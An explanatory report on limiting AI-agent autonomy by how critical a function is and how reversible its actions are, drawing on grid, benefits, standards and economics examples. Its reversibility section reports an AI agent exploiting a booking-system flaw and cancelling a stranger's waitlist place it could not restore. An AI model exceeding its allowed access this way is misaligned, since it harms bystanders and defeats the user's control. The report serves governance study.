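# Setting limits on AI autonomy by how critical a societal system is and how far its failures can be undone

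## The decision: how much AI may do alone, and in which systems

Limits on AI autonomy are rules about how much an AI system may do before a person must approve its actions, check them or take over. Grid operators, banks, shipping firms, benefit offices, courts and broadcasters need such rules. One proposal sets the limit by rating how much harm follows if a task goes wrong and how far people can undo a wrong action once they notice it.

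Two actions show what rules on AI autonomy must decide. On 12 June 2026, in Xinchang County in eastern China, heat and strong sun pushed solar output so high that power began to flow backwards through the local grid. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), an AI dispatch agent immediately ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines operated, and the reverse flow ended.

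In the other action, which is invented, an AI agent in an American state's benefits office compares a family's applications for food aid and health cover, finds slightly different income figures, and ends the food aid. Such mismatches can already push eligible people out of programmes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), and people a state has wrongly refused can go months without compensation even if they regain eligibility.

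A wrong command on a power line can cut electricity to many homes at once, which is a reason to require human approval, but a dispatcher who stops to review the command may be too slow to contain the fault. The benefit decision is less urgent. A caseworker could review it the next morning, and the household harmed by a mistake probably has little to fall back on. But stricter work rules and more frequent eligibility checks begin in 2027, and if a person must confirm every routine step, some families may wait longer for money the state owes them.

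People disagree partly because they weigh these drawbacks differently and partly because they are answering different questions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do in everyday life and work, found that participants judged separately how much of a task AI should perform, whether a person should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and what checks should be in place. Many wanted AI to do most of the work but still wanted to approve the consequential decisions. Those who trusted the agent more, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money favoured more automation. The tasks included travel and emotional support, so the results don't show what the public would accept in a system such as the power grid. They do suggest that asking only whether AI should do a task is too broad a question to produce agreement.

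### The terms

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI's definition emphasizes finishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model's control over its own steps and tools. For setting limits, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or equipment. The Xinchang dispatch system is an AI agent because it selects commands and sends them to generators and lines to keep the grid stable.

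An autonomy level is how much an AI system may do before a person must approve, check or take over. Two episodes in the same Chinese province show a low level and a high one. In July 2025, hours after a typhoon, a dispatcher in Jiaxing dealt with a tripped power line using help from an AI assistant (China Daily, 2025). Less than a year later, the Xinchang agent issued the commands itself.

Ratings apply to a function, meaning one job within a system, such as balancing grid frequency or stopping a person's benefit payments. A function's criticality is how much harm follows, and to how many people, if it fails or goes wrong. Pumping a city's drinking water is far more critical than laying out the water company's newsletter. Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost people can undo an action's effects once they notice the error. A clerk can restore a deleted web page from a backup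 in minutes but can't undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger who has read it.

A tier is a class of functions or actions that have the same maximum permitted autonomy level. For example, a grid company might put every switching command that its staff can reverse within a minute into one tier, and let an agent issue them while a dispatcher watches.

In a cascade, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it, as when a substation failure stops the pumps that supply a hospital with water. In a shared-cause failure, many systems fail at once because they use the same model, software or supplier, even if none depends on another. For example, if fifty benefit offices run the same model and an update makes it misread an income field, all fifty start making the same error at once.

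### Three answers

One policy would admit AI to engineered systems and keep it out of civic and cultural life. A power grid has goals that instruments can measure, and the readings usually show soon when control goes wrong. The company in Xinchang reported a solar forecast accuracy of 97.2 percent and a rise of about 32 percent in the local use of renewable energy over the year before, though a comparison between years cannot isolate what the agent contributed. Social life has no comparable measure of success. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, hold that automation works well in production and logistics but is less suitable for social systems, where human agency matters, and that no established science determines which goal to optimise. An agent that runs a city's public consultation would need a goal, but the choice of goal is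 what the citizens have come to argue about. Pournaras and colleagues do not call for a ban, and much of the handbook they introduce concerns ways AI could help democracy. The case for keeping AI out of civic and cultural life also draws on a fear that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, and in effect for good. If a public stops governing itself, there may be no repair equivalent to restoring power after a blackout.

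The opposite policy keeps AI out of infrastructure and allows it in civic and cultural uses, because a failure of power, water or emergency communications can kill within hours. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems cope with the kinds of variation found in their training data but struggle with cascades and novel crises, when infrastructure most needs sound control. They add that electricity and communications networks often turn a local fault into a much wider one. Practice in the United States leans the same way. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, describes utilities that use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, while outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back broader use. Cyber security agencies from five countries, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption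 of agentic AI services* (2026), would likewise confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, though that advice would also bar them from a good deal of civic work. A clumsy museum label or a poor film recommendation, by contrast, looks harmless, and somebody can correct it the same day.

The problem with that last step is scale. Michigan's auditor general reviewed 22,000 cases that an automated system had marked as fraud and found no fraud in 93 percent of them, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). An official might have corrected any one of those errors in an afternoon, but thousands of them together amounted to a serious failure of government.

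Both policies sort by sector, but an action's sector is a poor guide to its effects. The boundary of the critical sectors is also unclear. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities lists public administration alongside energy and drinking water. A third policy therefore sets limits by function, or even by individual action. Within one power grid, Sharma and Pursiainen would let machines balance load by the millisecond, because people are too slow to do it, provided that the designers have built in safeguards. They would require a person's approval before an AI system restores service or reconfigures the network, because an error in those tasks may cause major physical harm.

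The same reasoning applies within government. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) defend what they call a non-delegable core of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable the algorithms become. They regard accountability as part of what makes an exercise of public authority legitimate, so a more accurate model would not remove the requirement. They also consider it a failure of the state to leave a capable system unused where it would materially improve people's outcomes. On this view, a benefits office could use AI heavily to prepare a case, but an official would still have to answer for the decision to stop payment. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contrasts a harmless drafting assistant with an agent that has permission to alter records. The same clerk could use both, and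 a rule for the whole sector would treat them alike.

This answer has its own drawbacks. A ban on AI agents in power stations takes one sentence to write, and an inspector can see whether the company has broken it. To draw a line between functions, somebody has to list the functions, rate them, defend the ratings against managers who would like them lower, and revise them when the system changes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also points out that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for deploying an agent.

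A more serious objection is that many small actions, each harmless or reversible on its own, can add up to a large change. An assessor who rates actions one at a time could approve every step of the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sector policies still have the worse problem, because they forbid useful, low-risk work in restricted sectors and permit dangerous work elsewhere. Drawing the line between functions is the better starting point, provided the ratings also cover the combined effects of actions.

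### Four combinations of criticality and reversibility

The two ratings vary independently, and each combination has ordinary examples. They are easy to confuse because the disasters that come to mind first are both large and permanent.

| | People can undo the action | People cannot undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| Critical function | An agent changes how a power line operates, and a dispatcher changes it back | An agent restores power to a line while a repair crew is touching it |
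| Function that is not critical | An agent drafts a letter, and a clerk deletes the draft | An agent emails a chess club's membership list to a stranger |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts even ordinary messages to third parties, such as emails, among an agent's irreversible actions, along with financial transactions, changes to live databases and the release of code to live systems. It argues that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That condition matters because a rule based on irreversibility alone would require a person to approve every routine message an agent sends. A rule based only on how critical a system is would also work badly, because it would exclude agents from the millisecond balancing that no person can do by hand.

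The categories in the table are also less clear-cut than they look. A dispatcher can undo a wrong setting by switching the line back only if it has not yet damaged equipment or blacked out a hospital, so reversibility depends on how quickly somebody notices. The office can resume the family's food aid and pay the arrears, but it cannot undo the months in which the family skipped meals or fell behind on the rent, so stopping the aid is only partly reversible. Its criticality is also hard to rate. One wrongful stop severely harms one household, but an authority hands an agent the function of stopping benefits across a whole state, which can harm many thousands.

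### Why the decision is now practical

AI agents can now carry out long series of actions without human involvement between steps, and institutions are giving them real work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that releases of new agents accelerated sharply in 2025 as agents became more autonomous, and that this continued into 2026. It also reports that doubts about reliability and security still hold back adoption.

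Some governments are going ahead despite those doubts. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would move half of its government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Ministers and directors general will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt it. This gives them little reason to set strict limits later, which is an argument for setting limits beforehand. American states are taking smaller steps. Florida's legislators put an AI check of food-aid eligibility into the 2027 budget, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to streamline unemployment claims, Axios reports. In infrastructure, the company behind the Xinchang pilot plans to expand the system's use in the province.

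To set limits for each function, an authority must first rate how critical the function is, and then how far people can undo the actions an agent might take in performing it. Because a minor function may feed a vital one, the authority next traces how a minor failure could reach a core system, and corrects the ratings. It also needs a scale of autonomy, from advice to unsupervised action, and a rule that turns the ratings into a highest permitted level. The resulting limits must fit existing law and official guidance. Power grids are the natural place to try the method first because their functions are well defined. Payments and supply chains follow, then benefits, courts and elections, and finally news, culture and public debate, where cumulative change is hardest to rate. The authority must then check that the limits hold in use.

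## Rating how critical a function is

An authority rating criticality must first choose whether to rate a whole sector, an organisation, a single asset such as a substation, or a function. American officials have tried all four since 2001, and each choice has left out something different.

### Sectors, organisations, assets and functions

Rating whole sectors is quickest, but like a sector-wide policy on AI, it puts a grid company's control room and its press office in the same class.

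Rating whole organisations tells a regulator whom to contact. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of American infrastructure, has picked out about 100 vital companies. But a single rating for a company doesn't distinguish its payroll from its pumps. Size is also a poor measure of importance. A rule on reporting cyber incidents that CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover firms above a certain number of staff or amount of revenue, on the reasoning that attackers prefer large firms and do more damage there. A twelve-person firm that makes the only spare part for a city's water pumps would be exempt unless it met one of the rule's sector-specific criteria.

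Officials have struggled to list critical assets, even though assets seem more exact. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts how the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate critical sites, and how its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The entries included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations separately. Congress tightened the process in 2007, and the department later set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and harm to national security. The priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top class. CISA and other users told Congress's auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use.

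How much an asset matters depends on what else could do its job, so an inspector can't tell how critical it is by looking at the asset alone. Allied planners in the Second World War had persistent trouble finding the factories whose loss would cripple the Axis war economy, because the rest of the economy often compensated for the damage.

Rating functions rather than individual systems takes substitutes into account. Shortly after its founding in 2018, CISA drew up a list of 55 National Critical Functions, such as transmitting electricity. If one power line fails and a second can carry the load, that function continues. Functions also suit rules on autonomy because an operator gives an agent a specific job rather than a whole sector. But functions are often too broad for any one organisation to own or any inspector to visit, as with "Operate Government" on CISA's list. An authority can avoid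 this problem by rating narrower functions and recording which systems perform each one and which organisation answers for them.

The American government has not settled on whether to rate assets, functions or systems. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 gave asset lists more weight again, after a decade in which policy had favoured functions. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, now wants to concentrate on the systems that adversaries are most likely to target. That makes sense for defence against attackers, but an AI agent's mistakes may affect other systems.

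### Lists of sectors and functions

In 2001 Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, public health or safety. The definition is still law, and officials apply it through 16 sectors, including energy, water, finance, communications and government services.

The European Union lists critical sectors in two directives of December 2022. One of them, the NIS2 directive on cyber security, names eleven sectors of high criticality, including energy, banking, health and public administration, and seven other critical sectors, including food, chemicals and postal services. It generally covers medium-sized and larger organisations in those sectors, as well as some organisations of any size, such as a country's only provider of an essential service. A small firm that was the only maker of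 an essential pump part would be covered if regulators recognised its position.

The other directive, on critical entities, gave national governments until 17 July 2026 to identify particular organisations. Governments must consider how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, how severe and long a disruption would be, the organisation's market share, the area affected and the available alternatives. These factors come much closer to a criticality rating than a list of sectors does, but they are still meant for judging the disruption of a service.

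CISA's definition of a critical function is wider because it covers "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction", which would include a function that keeps running but produces wrong results. But CISA's list of critical functions doesn't rate how critical each one is. It includes both transmitting electricity and conducting elections, for example, without ranking one above the other.

### Thresholds for grids, federal computers and payments

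The North American grid has a more explicit scale. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage network, sorts the computer systems that run it into high, medium and low impact, and the class determines which security rules a company must follow. Under the newest version of the standard, *CIP-002-8*, the systems in a control centre that balances supply and demand are high impact if the centre covers at least 3,000 megawatts of generation, and medium impact if it covers at least 1,500 but less than 3,000. At a power plant of 1,500 megawatts or more, a shared control system is medium impact if a fault in it could affect that much generation within 15 minutes. Systems below the thresholds are low impact if they belong to a listed type of site, such as a substation.

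NERC uses points to rate control centres that run transmission lines. A line of 100 to 199 kilovolts counts for 250 points, one of 200 to 299 kilovolts for 700, and one of 300 to 499 kilovolts for 1,300. A total above 6,000 makes the centre medium impact. For example, a centre with four 345-kilovolt lines and two 230-kilovolt lines scores 4 × 1,300 + 2 × 700 = 6,600, so it is medium impact. If the company retires one of the 230-kilovolt lines, the score drops to 5,900 and the centre becomes low impact. This example assumes that no single substation is important enough to raise the rating by itself and that the exclusion for small local networks doesn't apply.

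The evidence for setting the threshold at 6,000 is fairly limited. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) cites a field test of 22 companies, some above the threshold and some below it. The simulated effect on the grid did not justify a medium rating for any of them. This suggests that the threshold is not too lax, but the test cannot show where serious harm begins because it included no serious cases.

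FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved the new version on 19 March 2026, but it cannot take effect before a related set of standards does. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the date those standards take effect. Until the new version takes effect, companies use version 5.1a, which FERC approved in 2016.

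Federal agencies rate their own computer systems by a different method, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. For each type of information in a system, an assessor estimates the harm if the wrong people read it (confidentiality), if somebody wrongly changes or destroys it (integrity), and if staff cannot get at it (availability). Limited harm is rated low, serious harm moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm high. For each of the three kinds of harm, the system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. A companion standard, FIPS 200 (2006), then gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings.

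This rule stops low ratings from offsetting a high one. It also pushes ratings up, because one sensitive file can make a large system high impact. An authority that used such ratings to set autonomy would bar agents from many harmless jobs. An assessor can avoid most of these needless restrictions by first splitting the system into functions and then applying the rule to each.

Payment regulators judge how critical a system is by its place among other systems. Under principles that international committees of central banks and securities regulators published in 2012, a payment system is systemically important if it could trigger or transmit disruption across the financial system. Regulators look for systems that are a country's only payment system or its largest by value, that mainly handle urgent, high-value payments, or that settle payments for other important financial infrastructure.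 They also expect such systems to recover quickly after a failure. This test suits its purpose but favours large sums. A scheme that pays benefits to a million poor households could move too little money to qualify, though many of those households would be short of food within a week if it stopped.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems use IEC 61508, an international standard whose second edition dates from 2010, to rate individual safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. An engineer estimates how badly an accident would hurt people, how often they are exposed, whether they could get out of the way, and how often the dangerous situation would arise without the safety function. How much the function must reduce the risk determines its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

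Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the company will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown that protects the tank may then fail in no more than one emergency in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. Each level has two ranges of permitted failure rates, and which one applies depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Chance of failure per emergency, if emergencies come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function acts more often or continuously |
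|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

An AI agent that performed a safety function continuously would have to meet the hourly rates, and testing alone could hardly show that it did. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 percent when λt is about 3. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ therefore needs about 3/λ hours without a failure. For SIL 3, λ is one in 10 million, so the test would take 30 million hours, or roughly 3,400 years. A thousand identical units could collect those hours in about three and a half years.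 The result would hold only if the test conditions matched those in actual use, the failures were independent of each other, and nobody updated the model in the meantime.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software, so engineers don't rely on failure counts there either. They specify what the program must do, review the design, and test each part against the specification. They can check much less of a learned model this way, because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody wrote a requirement for most of what it does. An unfamiliar input can also produce an error that no earlier test predicted. The 2010 edition classes AI as "not recommended" for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above.

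The usual way around the problem is to keep the safety function out of the model. An agent can adjust the tank's pressure from minute to minute while a separate, simple circuit shuts the valve at a fixed limit. This works well when somebody can state the limit in advance. It is harder to do in a benefits office, because no instrument can distinguish a correct refusal from a wrong one.

### A control centre, a billing system and a voter register

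A hypothetical utility has a control centre that balances 3,500 megawatts of generation. Its billing system sends invoices and can disconnect customers remotely through their smart meters. The city it serves keeps a voter register. NERC's standard binds only grid companies and FIPS 199 only federal agencies, so part of the comparison shows what an assessor would find by using their methods where the standards aren't binding.

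| | CIP-002-8 | FIPS 199 | National Critical Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control centre | High | High, for integrity and availability | Supports transmitting electricity |
| Billing system | No rating | Moderate, for customers' data and wrong bills | No function of its own |
| Voter register | No rating | Moderate or high, depending on how the assessor judges wrongful deletions | Supports conducting elections |

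The schemes agree only on the control centre. CISA's list gives the voter register the same standing, NERC's standard doesn't cover the register, and the register's FIPS 199 rating depends on judgement and on the date. Losing the register for a day in a month without elections is a nuisance, but losing it on election day could keep people from voting. The Congressional Research Service notes that policies built around resilience treat criticality as varying with time and circumstances. An assessor could apply this by giving the register two ratings, one for the weeks around an election and one for the rest of the year.

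The billing system comes out lowest, which is misleading because it can also disconnect customers. NERC gives a medium rating to some systems that can cut 300 megawatts of demand "without human operator initiation". If an average home draws 1.2 kilowatts, the billing system would cut that much by disconnecting 250,000 homes. It has no rating because the criterion covers only mandatory programmes that protect the grid when frequency or voltage falls, and the standard exempts most of distribution companies' other equipment. Assessors should not treat a missing rating as a low one. They would see the danger if they rated disconnection separately from invoicing.

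### Wrong decisions and civic harm

Most of these schemes measure lost service, not wrong decisions such as disconnecting a customer who has paid. Their wording is often broader than their measurements. NERC's standard, for example, refers to the misuse of a system as well as its loss, but its thresholds are in megawatts and kilovolts. FIPS 199 comes closest to covering wrong decisions with its rating for integrity, but an agent can read accurate records, leave them intact and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

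The automated system in Michigan that wrongly marked thousands of cases as fraud did harm while it was running. If it had broken down, the state would have investigated some real fraud late. An assessor should therefore estimate both the harm if a function stops and the harm if it keeps running with an error for as long as the error is likely to go unnoticed, then rate the function by the higher figure.

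Civic and cultural harm is harder to rate. American officials place museums and broadcasters in the commercial facilities sector, where the concern is mostly the safety of buildings and crowds. The EU directives count public administration as critical but exclude courts and parliaments from its definition, though the EU's AI Act separately lists some uses in courts and elections as high-risk. CISA's list of functions covers civic harm better than the sector lists do, because it includes conducting elections and preserving constitutional rights. None of the schemes has a threshold for lost public trust comparable to NERC's 3,000 megawatts, and it isn't clear what the unit would be. An assessor can count how many people a news feed or a public consultation reaches, but would have to describe in words how badly they might be harmed.

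### Whether AI is itself critical infrastructure

Lists also go out of date as society's dependence on each system changes. The 2024 memorandum required officials to update each sector's plan every two years, but Senator Warner's office (2026) complained in June that some sectors' cybersecurity plans had not changed for over a decade. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the agency's new plan mentions AI only briefly.

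*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges the president to designate AI as a critical sector. It uses a four-part test that CISA proposed for new sectors. The candidate must be a coherent group of assets with a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risks, and the coordination that comes with the designation must bring a real benefit. The paper's main argument on disruption is that a handful of companies build the models that other sectors use, so a flaw in one model could spread to many systems at once (a shared-cause failure).

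Andersen disagrees. He considers the data centres and communications behind AI "probably critical", but regards AI itself as a product of that infrastructure, so the dispute is mainly about the models. His view fits a power cut at a data centre well enough, but not a faulty update that could make a model give bad advice to grid operators and hospitals while every data centre worked perfectly.

Other critics question the value of the "critical infrastructure" label more than they question the danger. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the complaint that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts that agencies would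 fight over which one leads, and recalls that a similar campaign for space systems stalled. He still expects the government to cover the most advanced models one day, perhaps within an existing sector. The label would bring help such as threat intelligence and incident response, often for free. But CISA's director can already add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026.

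Designating AI as a sector of its own would do little to settle the limits on autonomy. It would give an AI company a federal agency to work with, but it would not determine whether a utility's AI agent may switch a line or disconnect a customer. The utility needs to know which model each of its functions runs on. If a critical function has no fallback that works without the model, the authority should rate the model's supplier as at least as critical as the function, whether or not AI is designated a sector.

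## Rating how far an action can be undone

In August 2026, news spread that an AI agent had made a change it could not undo to a gym's waiting list, a system that would rank at the bottom of any scale of criticality. An Australian man had asked the agent to book fitness classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), it found a security flaw and booked him in further ahead than the system normally allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The booking software let any user cancel anyone's reservation, so the agent removed the customer at the top of the list, and the man moved up to third. When he asked the agent to put the customer back, it replied that it could not and that the customer would have to rejoin at the back, Cyber Daily reports.

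The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), responded by advising people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where an agent may affect other users. Following that advice would have prevented the removal. If the man had applied it to every action, he would also have had to confirm each ordinary booking, which he could presumably have cancelled himself. An assessor who rated the two actions separately could require approval for the removal but not for ordinary bookings.

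### What to estimate

Reversibility depends on several factors that vary independently, so an assessor should estimate each one. The first is how long an error is likely to go unnoticed, because many remedies expire. For example, a backup kept for 30 days can't help with an error that staff find on day 40. The assessor also needs to know whether there is a known procedure for reversing the action, and how much time and money it takes. Some loss usually remains afterwards, so the assessor should estimate that too and identify who would bear it.

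| Action | Time until noticed | Undo path | Time and cost | What stays lost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sets a power line wrongly | Seconds or minutes | A dispatcher switches it back | Very little, if no equipment has failed | Any supply lost in the meantime | Customers on the line |
| An agent wrongly stops a family's food aid | Days or weeks | The office resumes the aid and pays arrears | Possibly months of appeals | Missed meals, late rent | The family |
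| An agent removes a stranger from a gym's waiting list | Minutes | None for the agent, though the gym's staff may have one | A phone call, if staff can help | The class, if it fills first | The stranger |
| An agent sends a medical record to the wrong person | Perhaps never | None | No sum restores secrecy | Privacy | The patient |

The man at the gym learned of the error almost at once, but his agent had no way to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must have the authority to restore that state without help from anyone else, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The agent could identify the place it had cancelled but had no authority to restore it. The gym's staff may have had that authority, so an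 assessor should record who can undo an action as well as whether anyone can.

Undoing an action is different from repairing the damage or compensating for it. A grid dispatcher can undo a switching command by returning the power line to its previous state. If the command burned out a transformer, engineers can repair the network by installing another, which may take months. Compensation leaves the harm in place and gives the injured person something else of value, such as money. An official who treats all three as making an action reversible will rate wrongly stopping someone's benefits as far more reversible than it is.

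Waghmare and Sufi use a scale of five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Can be restored exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed beforehand |
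| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone |

In the scale's own draft ratings, 333 of 536 tools that agents use fall into R0 and 115 into R4, so requiring approval for everything would mostly interrupt harmless steps. The scale's weakness for public bodies is in R2, where the equivalent outcome has to be acceptable to the party on whose authority the agent acts. In a benefits case, that party is the office, which might well regard arrears as equivalent to payment on time, but the family that skipped meals would not. A public authority should therefore judge equivalence from the position of whoever bears the loss. Canada's federal government already grades automated decisions partly by how reversible their effects are.

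Ratings also depend heavily on assumptions. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with an AI system's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Some disagreements were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Sufi is one of the authors and approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches, so the review cannot show how often independent assessors would agree. The same action can also have different results in different software. When the authors closed a browser tab holding unsaved plain text, reopening it recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An assessor therefore has to test the undo path on the system the agent will use.

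### What the ability to withdraw is worth

Environmental economists worked out in the 1970s why a permanent decision needs a stronger case than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. An analyst who only compares average benefits undervalues leaving the land alone for now, because waiting lets people use what they learn later. Economists call the value of this flexibility option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept based on dislike of risk.

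Suppose a city is considering an AI system that would bring a benefit of 10 in its first year. In the second year it would bring either a further 30 or a loss of 40, with even odds, and the city will know which by the end of the first year. Ignoring interest, the city has these options:

- Permanent adoption is worth 10 + ½ × 30 − ½ × 40 = 5.
- Waiting a year, and then adopting only if the news is good, is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15.
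- Adopting now and withdrawing if the news is bad is worth 10 + ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 25.

An analyst who considered only permanent adoption or permanent refusal would recommend adoption, because it is worth 5 and refusal is worth nothing. Waiting is worth 10 more than permanent adoption, and that difference is the option value. But adopting a system that the city can withdraw is better still, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait.

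Most withdrawals cost something. If withdrawing costs 20, the city pays that half the time, and the third option falls from 25 to 15, no better than waiting. Slow detection can also erase the advantage over waiting, even when withdrawing costs nothing. If the losses build up evenly through the second year and the city takes six months to notice them, it loses 20 before it withdraws.

Postponing the decision helps only if the city learns something while it waits, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The city might learn from laboratory tests or from another city's experience. If it could learn only by using the system itself, it would face the same even odds a year later. Adoption would then have an average value of −5, so the city would decline. Waiting would therefore be worth 0, less than even permanent adoption now,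 which is worth 5.

Economists who study AI disagree about how society learns about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about them over time, and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm shows up only through use. In that model, learning is a reason to adopt faster when adoption is reversible. When adoption is permanent, planners who expected a net benefit should slow down, while those who expected a net loss may still want to adopt a little to learn more. Gans adds that laboratory tests are less informative where people change their behaviour in response to the AI. A grid operator can learn a good deal from a simulator, but nobody has a comparable simulator for the effect of a news feed on public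 trust.

A pilot sometimes solves the problem, though pilots are better at finding frequent errors than rare ones, which they often miss. If the city tried the system permanently on a tenth of its cases and this showed for certain whether it was harmful, the pilot would be worth 1 + ½ × 30 − ½ × 4 = 14. In Gans's model, however, a smaller trial is less likely to reveal harm. If a pilot of that size had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing it, a year without bad news would lower the probability of harm from 50 to about 47 percent. Expansion is worthwhile only below about 43 percent, so the city still wouldn't have enough evidence to expand.

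Option value can also be a small part of the total. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which including option value mattered considerably less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. If an authority has badly misjudged the gains or losses from an AI system, adding an option value won't correct the decision.

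### Relative reachability, an early formal measure

Machine-learning researchers tried to make the agent itself consider reversibility. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase, but it would also stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state doesn't work well either, since it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

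Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the number of possibilities the agent destroys. It compares the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. For every possible state, it measures how much harder that state has become to reach, and then takes the average:

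d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and |S| is the number of possible states x. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it cannot. Because of the "max", states that have become easier to reach do not offset the losses. The designer multiplies d by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

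A room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four states, and the penalty is 0.75. In a room with many vases, each further breakage still raises the penalty, but by only half as much as the one before, so the eleventh adds less than 1/2000.

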